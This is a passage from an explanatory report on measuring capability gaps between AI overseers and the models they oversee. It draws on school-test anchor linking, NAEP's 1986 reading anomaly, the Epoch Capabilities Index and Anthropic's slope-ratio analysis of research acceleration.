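Recalculation works only with data that Arena already has. Testing an old model on new prompts requires that someone can still run it, and the policy requires developers to keep a listed model available for only 30 days. Mixtral's weights are public, so Arena could collect new votes on it at any time. It can't do this for a proprietary overseer that the developer has withdrawn, so that model's place on the scale will always depend on votes from when it was available.

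## Anchor questions and the 1986 reading anomaly in US school testing

Chess engine testers and Arena keep reference players fixed. School testing programmes can't, because the nine-year-olds who took the last test have grown older, so they repeat some of the old test's questions, called anchor questions, in the new one. A single fixed chess engine sets only the origin of a scale, but several anchor questions of different difficulty also set its unit.

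The method works as long as the difficulty of the anchor questions doesn't change. In 1986 the US national reading test accidentally broke this condition, and scores fell so steeply that the officials in charge refused to believe them.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Suppose last year's pupils answered 60% of their test correctly and this year's pupils answered 66% of a new one. We can't tell from the totals whether the pupils are better or the test is easier, but we can if the tests share some questions. If both groups got 60% of the shared questions right, the pupils are equally able and the new test is easier. If last year's pupils got 60% of the shared questions right and this year's got 66%, this year's pupils are better and the tests are about equally hard.

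Moses lists this as the "nonequivalent groups with anchor test" design, because the two groups needn't be equally able. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007) say in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* that it is probably the most common design in testing, since nobody has to sit two full tests.

Testing specialists then convert scores from the new scale to the old one. They can fit both years' answers at once with a single item response model, or hold the anchor questions at their old difficulties while fitting the new test. The option that *IRT Equating using mirt*, a teaching text, puts first is to fit each test separately and work out the conversion afterwards. Each fit sets its own origin and unit, so every anchor question ends up with two difficulties, and the differences between them reveal A and B in

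old-scale score = A × new-scale score + B

Mean–sigma linking chooses A and B so that the anchor difficulties have the same spread and the same average after conversion:

A = standard deviation of the old difficulties / standard deviation of the new ones

B = mean of the old difficulties − A × mean of the new ones

Suppose three anchor questions have difficulties of −1.0, 0.0 and 1.0 on the old scale and −1.4, −0.2 and 1.0 on the new one. The new difficulties are spread 1.2 times as widely, so A = 1/1.2 = 0.833. Their mean is −0.2 and the old mean is 0, so B = 0.833 × 0.2 = 0.167. A new score of 1.0 converts to 0.833 + 0.167 = 1.0. This score happens to stay the same with these numbers, but a new score of 0 becomes 0.167 and a new score of 2 becomes 1.83.

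A and B also show how the two groups of pupils differ. If each fit gives its own group an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new pupils average 0.167 on the old scale, with a standard deviation of 0.833. They are slightly better on average than the old group and less spread out.

### When an anchor question leaks

Suppose somebody posts the third question online before the new test. More pupils get it right, and its difficulty on the new test falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The same formulas give A = 1.20 and B = 0.56, so a new score of 1.0 converts to 1.76. The new pupils' average rises from 0.17 to 0.56, which more than triples their apparent improvement.

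The leak also distorts the gaps between pupils. Two pupils with new scores of −0.5 and 1.5 should be 1.67 apart on the old scale, but the faulty link puts them 2.40 apart, 44% too far. If all three questions had leaked and become 0.8 easier, A would have stayed at 0.833 and only B would have been wrong. The link would then have exaggerated the year's progress but not changed the gap between the two pupils.

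That holds only if everyone has seen the leaked questions. If only one of the two pupils has seen them, that pupil's score rises relative to the other's, and no conversion of the whole scale can undo it. Leaks into AI training data can easily be uneven in the same way, because a new model may have trained on questions that appeared online after its older overseer's training ended.

### Comparing whole curves

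Mean–sigma linking uses only the difficulties and treats them all as equally well known. But the estimated difficulty of a very hard question can be wrong by a lot and barely change the predictions for most pupils. With a discrimination of 1, a pupil of ability 0 has a 1.8% chance of answering a question of difficulty 4 correctly and a 0.7% chance for one of difficulty 5. Few pupils will get either right, so the data barely distinguish the two values, yet the full one-unit difference goes into the standard deviation used for linking.

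Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord proposed a method that uses more of the information in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (1982). For each level of ability, the item response formula gives the chance of answering each anchor question correctly, and the sum of these chances is the expected score on the anchor. Plotting the expected score against ability gives a characteristic curve. One curve comes from the old difficulties and discriminations, and another from the new ones after conversion. Characteristic-curve linking chooses A and B to minimize the sum, over a range of abilities, of

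(old expected score − converted new expected score)²

A related method by Haebara compares the curves question by question and then adds up the differences. Another method, mean–mean linking, calculates A from the average discriminations instead of the spread of the difficulties.

If every question in the example has a discrimination of 1 on the old scale and 0.833 on the new one, and the leak changes only the third question's difficulty, the methods give these results:

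| Link | A | B | A new score of 1.0 becomes | A new gap of 2.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, no leak | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Mean–sigma, with leak | 1.20 | 0.56 | 1.76 | 2.40 |
| Characteristic curve, with leak | 0.89 | 0.41 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Mean–mean, with leak | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 1.67 |

The curve method cuts the error in the gap from 44% to about 7%. Mean–mean linking shows no error in the gap, but only because the example doesn't change the questions' discriminations. A real leak probably would, since weak pupils who had seen the answer would do as well as strong ones. All the methods still overestimate how much the pupils have improved, so it's still necessary to find the leaked question even with a better formula, which only reduces the error.

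### Screening for drifted questions

A question's difficulty can change even if the question hasn't leaked. The science test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US national testing programme, included a question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over those years, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils knew more science. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, takes the example from the statistician Rebecca Zwick and adds that a question can also get harder as its content becomes dated.

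The usual defence is to convert each anchor question's new difficulty to the old scale and check whether it is close to the old value. NAEP's analysts drop questions whose difficulty has changed a lot, along with very difficult questions and those that fit the model badly.

When the anchor has only a few questions, this check can flag the wrong one. After the faulty mean–sigma link above, the three converted difficulties are −1.12, 0.32 and 0.80, against old values of −1.0, 0.0 and 1.0. The middle question has the largest discrepancy, although the third is the one that leaked. If an analyst drops the middle question and refits, A rises to 1.25 and B to 0.75, and a new score of 1.0 converts to 2.0, even further from the true value.

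A longer anchor solves this. Suppose there are thirty anchor questions, ten at each of the three difficulties, and one of the hardest ten leaks. The faulty link then converts a score of 1.0 to 1.05. Under that link, the leaked question's difficulty differs from its old value by 0.64, and no other question's differs by more than 0.05, so the leaked question is easy to identify, and dropping it restores the correct link exactly.

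Kolen points out that a question may become easier because it has drifted or because schools now teach its subject better, and the analyst sees the same change in both cases. If schools improve their teaching of fractions and the analyst drops every fractions question that has become easier, the screening removes evidence of real progress.

The statistician Harvey Goldstein argued in 1983 that absolute trends may not be worth measuring when some questions become easier over time and others harder. He preferred relative comparisons, such as whether the gap between boys and girls in science is narrowing, because both groups take the same test at the same time. For the same reason, a capability gap is a safer measure than a single score. But the size of a gap depends on which questions are in the test, as NAEP later found.

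### How long an anchor should be, and what should be in it

A common rule of thumb is that an anchor should be at least a fifth as long as the test, or about 30 questions if the test is very long. In a simulation comparing linking methods, Hanson and Beguin gave their 60-question tests anchors of 10 and 20 questions.

Testing more pupils doesn't make up for having few anchor questions. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) point out in *Two Watches* that linking error comes from the sample of shared questions, so it remains even when almost every child in a state takes the test. If each question's difficulty shifts by about 0.2 from one year to the next, the average of three anchor questions shifts by about 0.12, and the average of thirty by about 0.04.

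The anchor should also be a small version of the whole test, with the same mix of subjects and the same range of difficulty. If the test is half algebra and the anchor is all geometry, and students improve only at algebra, the test will appear to have gotten easier. The wording of the anchor questions must be identical in both years, and each should appear at about the same place in the booklet.

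Florida neglected the last of these points in its 2006 reading test for third-graders. Its anchor had up to 28 questions, in four sets of about seven, each attached to one reading passage. Since 2004 these questions had not counted towards pupils' scores, so the state could keep them secret when it published the rest of the test. But in 2006 they appeared an average of 19.4 places earlier than when pupils had last answered them.

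Children do better on questions near the start of a test. Geisinger and colleagues found a correlation of −0.58 between how far an anchor question had moved and how much its success rate had changed, so the questions that moved furthest forward tended to gain the most. Linking the tests through these questions meant that those gains were counted as higher reading ability. The share of third-graders rated proficient rose from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69% in 2007, when the average shift was only 4.6 places.

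Geisinger and colleagues could not rule out some real improvement in 2006. Reading results had jumped at least as much in grades 6 and 7 that year, and in grade 4 in 2004. Still, they judged the moved questions by far the most likely cause. They advised Florida not to rescore the test, because no formula could determine how much each change of position had affected scores.

### The fall that nobody believed

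NAEP had a similar problem on a national scale twenty years earlier. Congress requires it to track what American pupils know, and in the 1980s it tested a sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Reading scores rose between 1971 and 1984, though they levelled off in the 1980s. The 1986 results showed steep falls for 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight rise for 13-year-olds.

*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, as saying that "the drops were so significant that, if true," everyone would already have noticed. Oddly, 13-year-olds showed no such drop. NAEP's other tests that year looked normal, and when officials asked test publishers and state governments about their own reading tests, none had seen a similar decline. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends and looked for a mistake.

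The staff considered explanations ranging from sampling methods to the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which had happened on a testing day. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the many changes in how NAEP gave the test. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had described several of these in advance, including a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period for all three groups and the inclusion of four subjects. Any of these changes, or several together, could have lowered the scores, but the existing data couldn't show by how much because nobody had taken both versions under comparable conditions.

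### The review panel and Jeanne Chall

The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. Most of the panel also blamed the test's design, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more questions about their backgrounds.

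The panel suggested that the 1984 scores might also have been unusually high. Stricter graduation requirements may have led more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained. The comparison pool would then have changed, as it does when weak players leave a chess rating list.

Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and that changes in teaching had caused it. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, and she thought this had hurt the weakest 9-year-olds most.

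One of the panel's findings fits her argument. Haertel noted that the spread between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, and the testing contractor's review had looked only at averages. We would expect a wider spread if weak readers had lost their phonics lessons. But the majority thought the new conditions could also have hurt weak pupils most, so the wider spread is consistent with both explanations.

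The main objection to Chall's view was timing. Haertel accepted that there might be reasons to expect some decline, but replied that curricula don't change fast enough to produce such a large one in two years. State tests also showed no similar fall, which counts against her view because a national decline in reading would have appeared in their results.

### The 1988 experiment

NAEP settled most of the argument by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils in 1988. Pupils of the same age in the same year should read equally well on average, whichever version they get, so a difference in their scores measures the effect of the version. Subtracting this effect from the fall between 1984 and 1986 leaves the real change:

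real change = (1986 score on the new version − 1984 score on the old version) − (1988 score on the new version − 1988 score on the old version)

In an invented example, pupils average 220 on the old version in 1984 and 210 on the new version in 1986, an apparent fall of 10 points. In 1988, one sample averages 220 on the old version and another averages 212 on the new one. The new version therefore lowers scores by 8 points, so the real fall from 1984 to 1986 is 2 points. This assumes that the new version has the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

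Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. According to Rothman (1990) in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they attributed the steep fall in the 1986 results mainly to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. In *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (1992), Zwick attributed the fall only "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions.

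Chall was therefore right that some of the decline was real, but that part was small, and because scores recovered within two years, it doesn't look like the result of a lasting change in how schools taught reading. The recovery also makes it less likely that the 1984 scores were a fluke. Zwick and colleagues admitted that they didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP never put the 1986 scores back into its reading trend, so its official chart goes straight from 1984 to 1988.

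In the original analysis, 13-year-olds' scores rose slightly, but in the corrected one they fell slightly, so the new version of the test must have raised their scores a little while lowering those of 9- and 17-year-olds. The 1986 results would therefore have overstated the gap between 9- and 13-year-olds and understated the gap between 13- and 17-year-olds. Subtracting one group's score from another's in the same year cancels an error that affects both equally, but this error was different at each age.

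### Do not change the measure

Zwick and colleagues ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

The item response formula does not reveal this problem because it assumes that a question works equally well anywhere in any booklet. *Context Effects* (2008), part of NAEP's technical documentation, explains that NAEP no longer relies on this assumption. NAEP keeps questions together in fixed blocks, replaces only a few blocks after each assessment, and uses identical booklets and timing for the questions that measure change.

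For the same reason, NAEP prefers to link two tests through people instead of questions whenever it can. It gives the tests to two random samples from the same population and matches the results, as in the 1988 experiment. This doesn't require any question to work the same way in both tests. AI researchers can give both versions to the same model, because a model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or remember the first one.

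### A frozen test beside a revised one

A test that never changes goes out of date. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes the aims that NAEP published in 1970 for its first mathematics and reading tests. Seventeen-year-olds were expected to be able to use a slide rule, and readers were expected to know how to use a library's card catalogue. A test that still asked about these skills would mostly measure how much school teaching had changed.

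NAEP responded by running a main test that changes as teaching changes and a long-term trend test that stays as close as possible to its old form. The trend test keeps the same booklets, procedures and group definitions, and Kolen reports that from 1988 it used almost the same questions each time. Its content still follows the aims of the 1979–80 reading assessment and the 1981–82 mathematics assessment.

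The trend test has lasted well in those two subjects. K-12 Dive reported in June 2026 that the 2025 round had tested about 15,000 nine-year-olds and 16,000 thirteen-year-olds. Nine-year-olds read better than in 1971, while thirteen-year-olds had made no significant progress in more than fifty years. The science test ended when NAEP's governing board left it out of the 2004 round, because the questions were badly out of date and nobody could see how to write comparable new ones.

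NAEP changed the reading and mathematics trend tests in 2004, partly to let more pupils with disabilities take part. It avoided the mistake of 1986 by running the old and modified versions side by side. About 14,000 pupils in each subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the modified one in reading and 22,000 in mathematics. The two sets of results differed by only a few points, and NAEP could report both on the existing scale.

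### Why the two lines disagree

Haertel writes that the trends from the main test and the trend test "do not quite match up" where they cover the same years. The tests differ in so many ways that both trends could be right. The trend test is mainly multiple choice and groups pupils by age, while the main test has many more questions that pupils answer in their own words and groups them by school year. The person giving the trend test recorded each pupil's race by observation, while the main test relied chiefly on what pupils reported. This difference had a large effect on who counted as Hispanic.

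Even gaps within a single year depend on the test. Kolen compared boys' and girls' scores on the two 1996 science tests. The median boy led the median girl by 8.8 points among 13-year-olds on the trend test, and by 3 points among eighth graders, who are about the same age, on the main test. The tests use different scales, so Kolen divided each lead by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles on that test. By this measure, the gap was more than twice as wide on the trend test (0.34) as on the main test (0.13).

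Kolen suspects that the trend test's larger share of multiple-choice questions explains part of the difference, but says the cause is hard to determine. Goldstein's relative comparisons would not have helped, because anyone who followed the gap on the trend test before 1996 and on the main test afterwards would have seen it shrink by more than half in a year.

Trends can also diverge when tests carry different stakes. A third set of tests, run by American states, affects schools' reputations and sometimes teachers' careers. Reardon and colleagues compared two-year trends on these tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Over a decade, that difference would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation. Teachers who prepare pupils for a particular test may raise its scores more than they raise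 the underlying skill, much as developers can tune a model for a particular benchmark.

After allowing for noise, Reardon and colleagues estimated the correlation between the two sets of trends at between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the period and on how much linking error they assumed. NAEP is an imperfect standard too, because it tests only around 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, which makes about half of the variation in its two-year state trends noise. In some cases the trend on a state's own test, once shrunk to allow for its errors, predicts the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's observed result does. State tests cover nearly every pupil, but they often change, and only 17% kept a comparable scale between 2013 and 2015.

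### Replacing a test without losing the trend

Kolen considered whether NAEP could go back to a single test, and thought two plans deserved further study. In one, NAEP keeps the separate trend test but replaces a few questions at a time, using anchor questions to equate each new version to the last. College admissions tests already work this way. The plan needs no new methods, but it allows only small changes, because equating works only if the old and new versions measure the same skills in the same way.

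In the other plan, NAEP drops the trend test and measures trends with the main one. Whenever it substantially revises the main test, it runs the old and new versions side by side for several years. The link between them is much weaker than equating, since the two versions may measure somewhat different skills and the link may not hold from one year to another. But if the first link fails, the old test is still in use, and a few more rounds of both can supply the data for a better one. In the meantime, NAEP has to pay for two tests and explain to the public why it has two sets of scores.

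## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining benchmarks through shared models

School testing programmes link two tests by repeating some questions from the old test in the new one. AI benchmarks come from separate teams and rarely share questions, but the same model is often tested on many of them, so its scores can link them. If a model scores 95% on a benchmark from 2019 and 10% on one from 2025, the second is harder, and enough pairs of scores like this show how much harder.

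Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses these overlaps to place more than 200 models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes it possible to measure the capability gap between an old overseer and a new system even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic now uses its own version when it judges whether AI is speeding up its research.

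### One curve for every benchmark

The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. This is the two-parameter item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

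Ho and colleagues worked with whole benchmarks, so they could include many for which nobody has published the individual answers. The drawback is that a benchmark's weight depends on how its makers package it. If they split it into two similar halves, the same questions get twice the weight.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. They exclude models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. The fitting procedure searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the observed ones. It used no release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores themselves.

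The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary, as in any item response model. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Each additional unit of capability therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by about 2.7. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. WinoGrande is nearly useless for separating the newest models, and the index places them on this scale only through a chain of harder benchmarks.

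### Carrying the scale forward

A small invented example shows how the chain works. Two of these four models took both benchmarks:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50.0% | not taken | 0 |
| Model 2 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 1 |
| Model 3 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 2 |
| Model 4 | not taken | 88.1% | 3 |

The old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the log-odds of a model's score on it equal the model's capability. This puts Models 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 1 and 2. On the new benchmark, the log-odds are −2 for Model 2 and 0 for Model 3. Model 3 is 1 unit more capable and its log-odds are 2 higher, so the new slope is 2. Model 3 scored 50%, so the new difficulty equals Model 3's capability, which is 2. Model 4 has log-odds of 2 on the new benchmark, which puts it 2/2 = 1 unit above that difficulty, at 3. Models 1 and 4 are therefore 3 units apart,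 although they have no benchmark in common.

Joining two benchmarks requires at least two shared models. If only Model 3 had taken both, we would know the new benchmark's difficulty but not its slope, and Model 4's capability could be anywhere above 2.

An error in one model's score also shifts the estimates for models further along the chain. Suppose a better prompt raises Model 3's score on the old benchmark from 88.1% to 90%. Its capability becomes 2.20, the new benchmark's slope falls to 1.67, and Model 4 moves from 3 to 3.39. This 1.9-point change in score widens the gap between Models 3 and 4 by 20%, even though Model 4 never took the old benchmark.

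Errors like this partly average out across many shared models, unless they all go in the same direction, which could happen if developers test newer models with better prompts or more computing time. This is a concern because many of the scores came from outside sources that used different test setups for different models.

### Half a unit a year

Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The result doesn't depend much on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the statistical model 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year.

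They also compared capability with the time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), and gave

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, a rise of 0.19 units doubles the time horizon. At 0.55 units a year, it doubles about every four months.

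Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the combined scale. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The comparison supports the combined scale, though perhaps less than its R² of 0.85 suggests, because capability and time horizons both tend to rise with each new generation, and any two quantities that do this will be correlated.

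### New benchmarks look too hard

The newest benchmarks should separate the newest models, but their difficulties are the least certain. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates these difficulties, because most models still score near zero, where the curve is almost flat.

Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 1% and 3% on a new benchmark. The formula gives a slope of 2.2 and a difficulty of 4.05. If the weaker model had scored 1.5% instead, the slope would be 1.4 and the difficulty 4.95. That half-point change in one score raises the estimated difficulty by 0.9 units, equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. The initial capability estimate for the first model to score 50% on the benchmark would then be too high, unless its scores on other benchmarks lowered it.

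*A Benchmark Is a Sensor* uses the index as a toy model to describe a more general trade-off. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences between models near that level, but can barely distinguish models far above or below it. Spreading the questions from easy to hard covers more models, but leaves fewer questions at each level and therefore adds noise.

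### Models with the same score can have different skills

A single number can't show that a model is good at one thing and bad at another. Ho and colleagues looked for such models by comparing actual scores with those the formula predicted. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Another analysis of nearly the same data found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. The first is close to general capability. The second, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

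This matters for oversight because an overseer has a specific job. If a Claude model oversees a Gemini model with the same general capability, the measured gap is zero, but the Claude model may be better at programming and worse at checking claims about images.

The single number still works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81. Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

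### The index in 2026

The public index has changed since the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now uses 41 benchmarks. Its scale no longer depends on WinoGrande. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the raw results are rescaled linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Two fixed models set the scale's origin and unit, whereas a single pinned chess engine sets only the origin. The two models were 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one of those units is about 24 points and 0.55 units is about 13 points. This is close to the current trend. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

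Epoch AI says it may revisit these two fixed points. As long as it keeps them, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 will be exactly 20 points, regardless of new evidence. If new benchmarks raised the estimated difference between these two models from 0.84 to 1.00 of the old units, the conversion would shrink every other gap to compensate. The gap between two newer models half a unit apart would fall from 11.9 points to 10.

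Epoch AI has also replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of one best value. The published score is the average of that range, and a 90% interval shows the uncertainty. The fit also learns how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at 50%, the standard deviation of a score is

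2s√(μ(1 − μ))

With s at 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points for a model expected to score 50% but only 4.4 points for one expected to score 95%. A five-point miss therefore counts for more near the top of the scale, whereas the old method gave it the same weight everywhere.

The entry rule is also stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of where it belongs on the scale. How informative a score is also depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty much better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

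Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index. For an overseer that reviews code, the software version is a better guide than the general index, as long as the overseer and the model it oversees both have enough scores in that field.

### How far old scores move

Epoch AI refits every score whenever new results come in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that values "may shift slightly" even for models whose own data haven't changed. For weak old models, the differences between versions can be large. Epoch AI's *Phi-2*, a profile of a small Microsoft model from 2023, gives different scores for four models from those in the data behind the frontier trend:

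| Model | Score in the profile | Score in the trend data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 69 | 90.7 |
| Yi 6B | 95 | 104.2 |
| Phi-2 | 97 | 107.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 113 | 118.2 |

Each score in the profile lies inside the model's 90% interval in the trend data, so any one difference could be ordinary uncertainty. But the scores differ systematically, with each model's distance below the fixed point at 130 between 26% and 36% smaller in the trend data. The gap between Phi-1.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is 44 points in the profile and 27.5 in the trend data. A point at the bottom of the scale therefore has a different size in the two versions, much as it did in chess before and after FIDE's correction.

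Comparing an old overseer's score from one version of the index with a new system's score from the other could make the measured gap wrong by 10 points or more. Both scores should come from the same version, and they are most reliable near the two fixed models.

### Fixing the anchors before adding new benchmarks

Adding a new benchmark to the Epoch index can change the estimated difficulty of an old one, because a single fit estimates all the parameters. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) prevents this with fixed-parameter linking, a method that NAEP and other school testing programs also use. Zhu first fits only a set of anchor benchmarks, then keeps their difficulties and slopes fixed while a second fit estimates everything else.

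The scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks. GPQA Diamond sets the origin and unit, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, so that it connected the two periods. The newer models' scores also needed a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which excluded saturated benchmarks. Ten benchmarks qualified.

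A new benchmark with only a few scores can't distort a scale built this way. But any fault in an anchor affects every later score, and more data on other benchmarks won't correct it. Zhu therefore tested whether the anchors worked the same way for models released at different times. Six of the nine anchors the test could check did not. This is the pattern we would expect if questions had leaked into newer models' training data, but it doesn't prove they did.

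Removing the six suspect anchors hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the old and new lists was 0.998), but it did change the spacing between them. The spacing matters for Zhu's estimate of how fast quality-adjusted AI prices fall, which depends on how much capability has risen. Under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, removing the anchors roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

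The six faulty anchors produced nearly the same ranking of models as the others but a rather different amount of progress. A sensible ranking therefore doesn't show that a scale spaces models correctly, and a capability gap depends on that spacing just as measured progress does.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, had crossed a threshold in its safety policy. One way to cross it is for AI to speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model therefore tracks the company's progress on an internal version of the Epoch index.

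This version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its numbers aren't directly comparable with the public index. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to estimate Mythos Preview's score precisely, so the score has wide error bars.

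To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores over time of models that had advanced its own frontier, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got slope ratios (the later slope divided by the earlier one) between 1.86 and 4.3.

The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the estimated speedup, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points a year. Models released in November and February score exactly on that trend, and a third, released in April, scores 5 points above it. From November to April, scores rose 11.25 points in five months, or 27 a year, which is 1.8 times the old rate. From February to April, they rose 7.5 points in two months, or 45 a year, which is 3 times the old rate. The second ratio is higher because the same 5-point lead is spread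 over a shorter time. If the third model's score could be wrong by 4 points either way, the second ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.6.

Ho and colleagues had already run a similar test on the public data. They found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just under the doubling they were looking for. But when they ran the test on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

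Anthropic used it in roughly that way. It accepted that its progress had bent upwards but concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace, for four reasons:

- Staff who worked on the advances said they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but can't publish the details.
- The slope reflects help from the models that came before Mythos Preview. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would appear only in later models.
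- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
- Several early reports of major research contributions by the model turned out to be smaller than they had first seemed.

These reasons all concern the cause of the bend, which no capability index can reveal. The second reason is also a worrying limitation, because if AI did begin to double the pace of research, the index would show it only after the next models had arrived. Anthropic's main evidence that the model hadn't crossed the threshold was its staff's daily experience that the model couldn't replace senior researchers. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

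### What later cards did

Over the next few months, it became clear how much these scores depend on the chosen benchmarks. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 used only 11 evaluations to place the new model, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Anthropic recalculated the two older scores on the same 11 evaluations, so the three are comparable. The slope ratios did not change because Opus 4.8 had not advanced the frontier.

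By July the set had grown again. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on 40 benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on 67. Anthropic treats the two scores as statistically indistinguishable. Opus 5 was above the old trend, unlike Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but Anthropic saw no acceleration beyond the change it had found with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic refits the whole scale for each update, so old scores move, though by less than their error bars. These shifts can still affect the measured gap between two models. Subtracting Opus 4.7's May score from Opus 5's July score gives 8.0 points, while Epoch AI's single public list puts the same models 5.7 points apart. Anthropic and Epoch AI use different benchmarks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from mixing two of Anthropic's fits.

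Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also performed differently in a small trial outside the index. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one protein but not to a closely related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very little evidence, but a model that gets stuck this way would be a poor overseer regardless of its index score.

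### Are the points evenly spaced?

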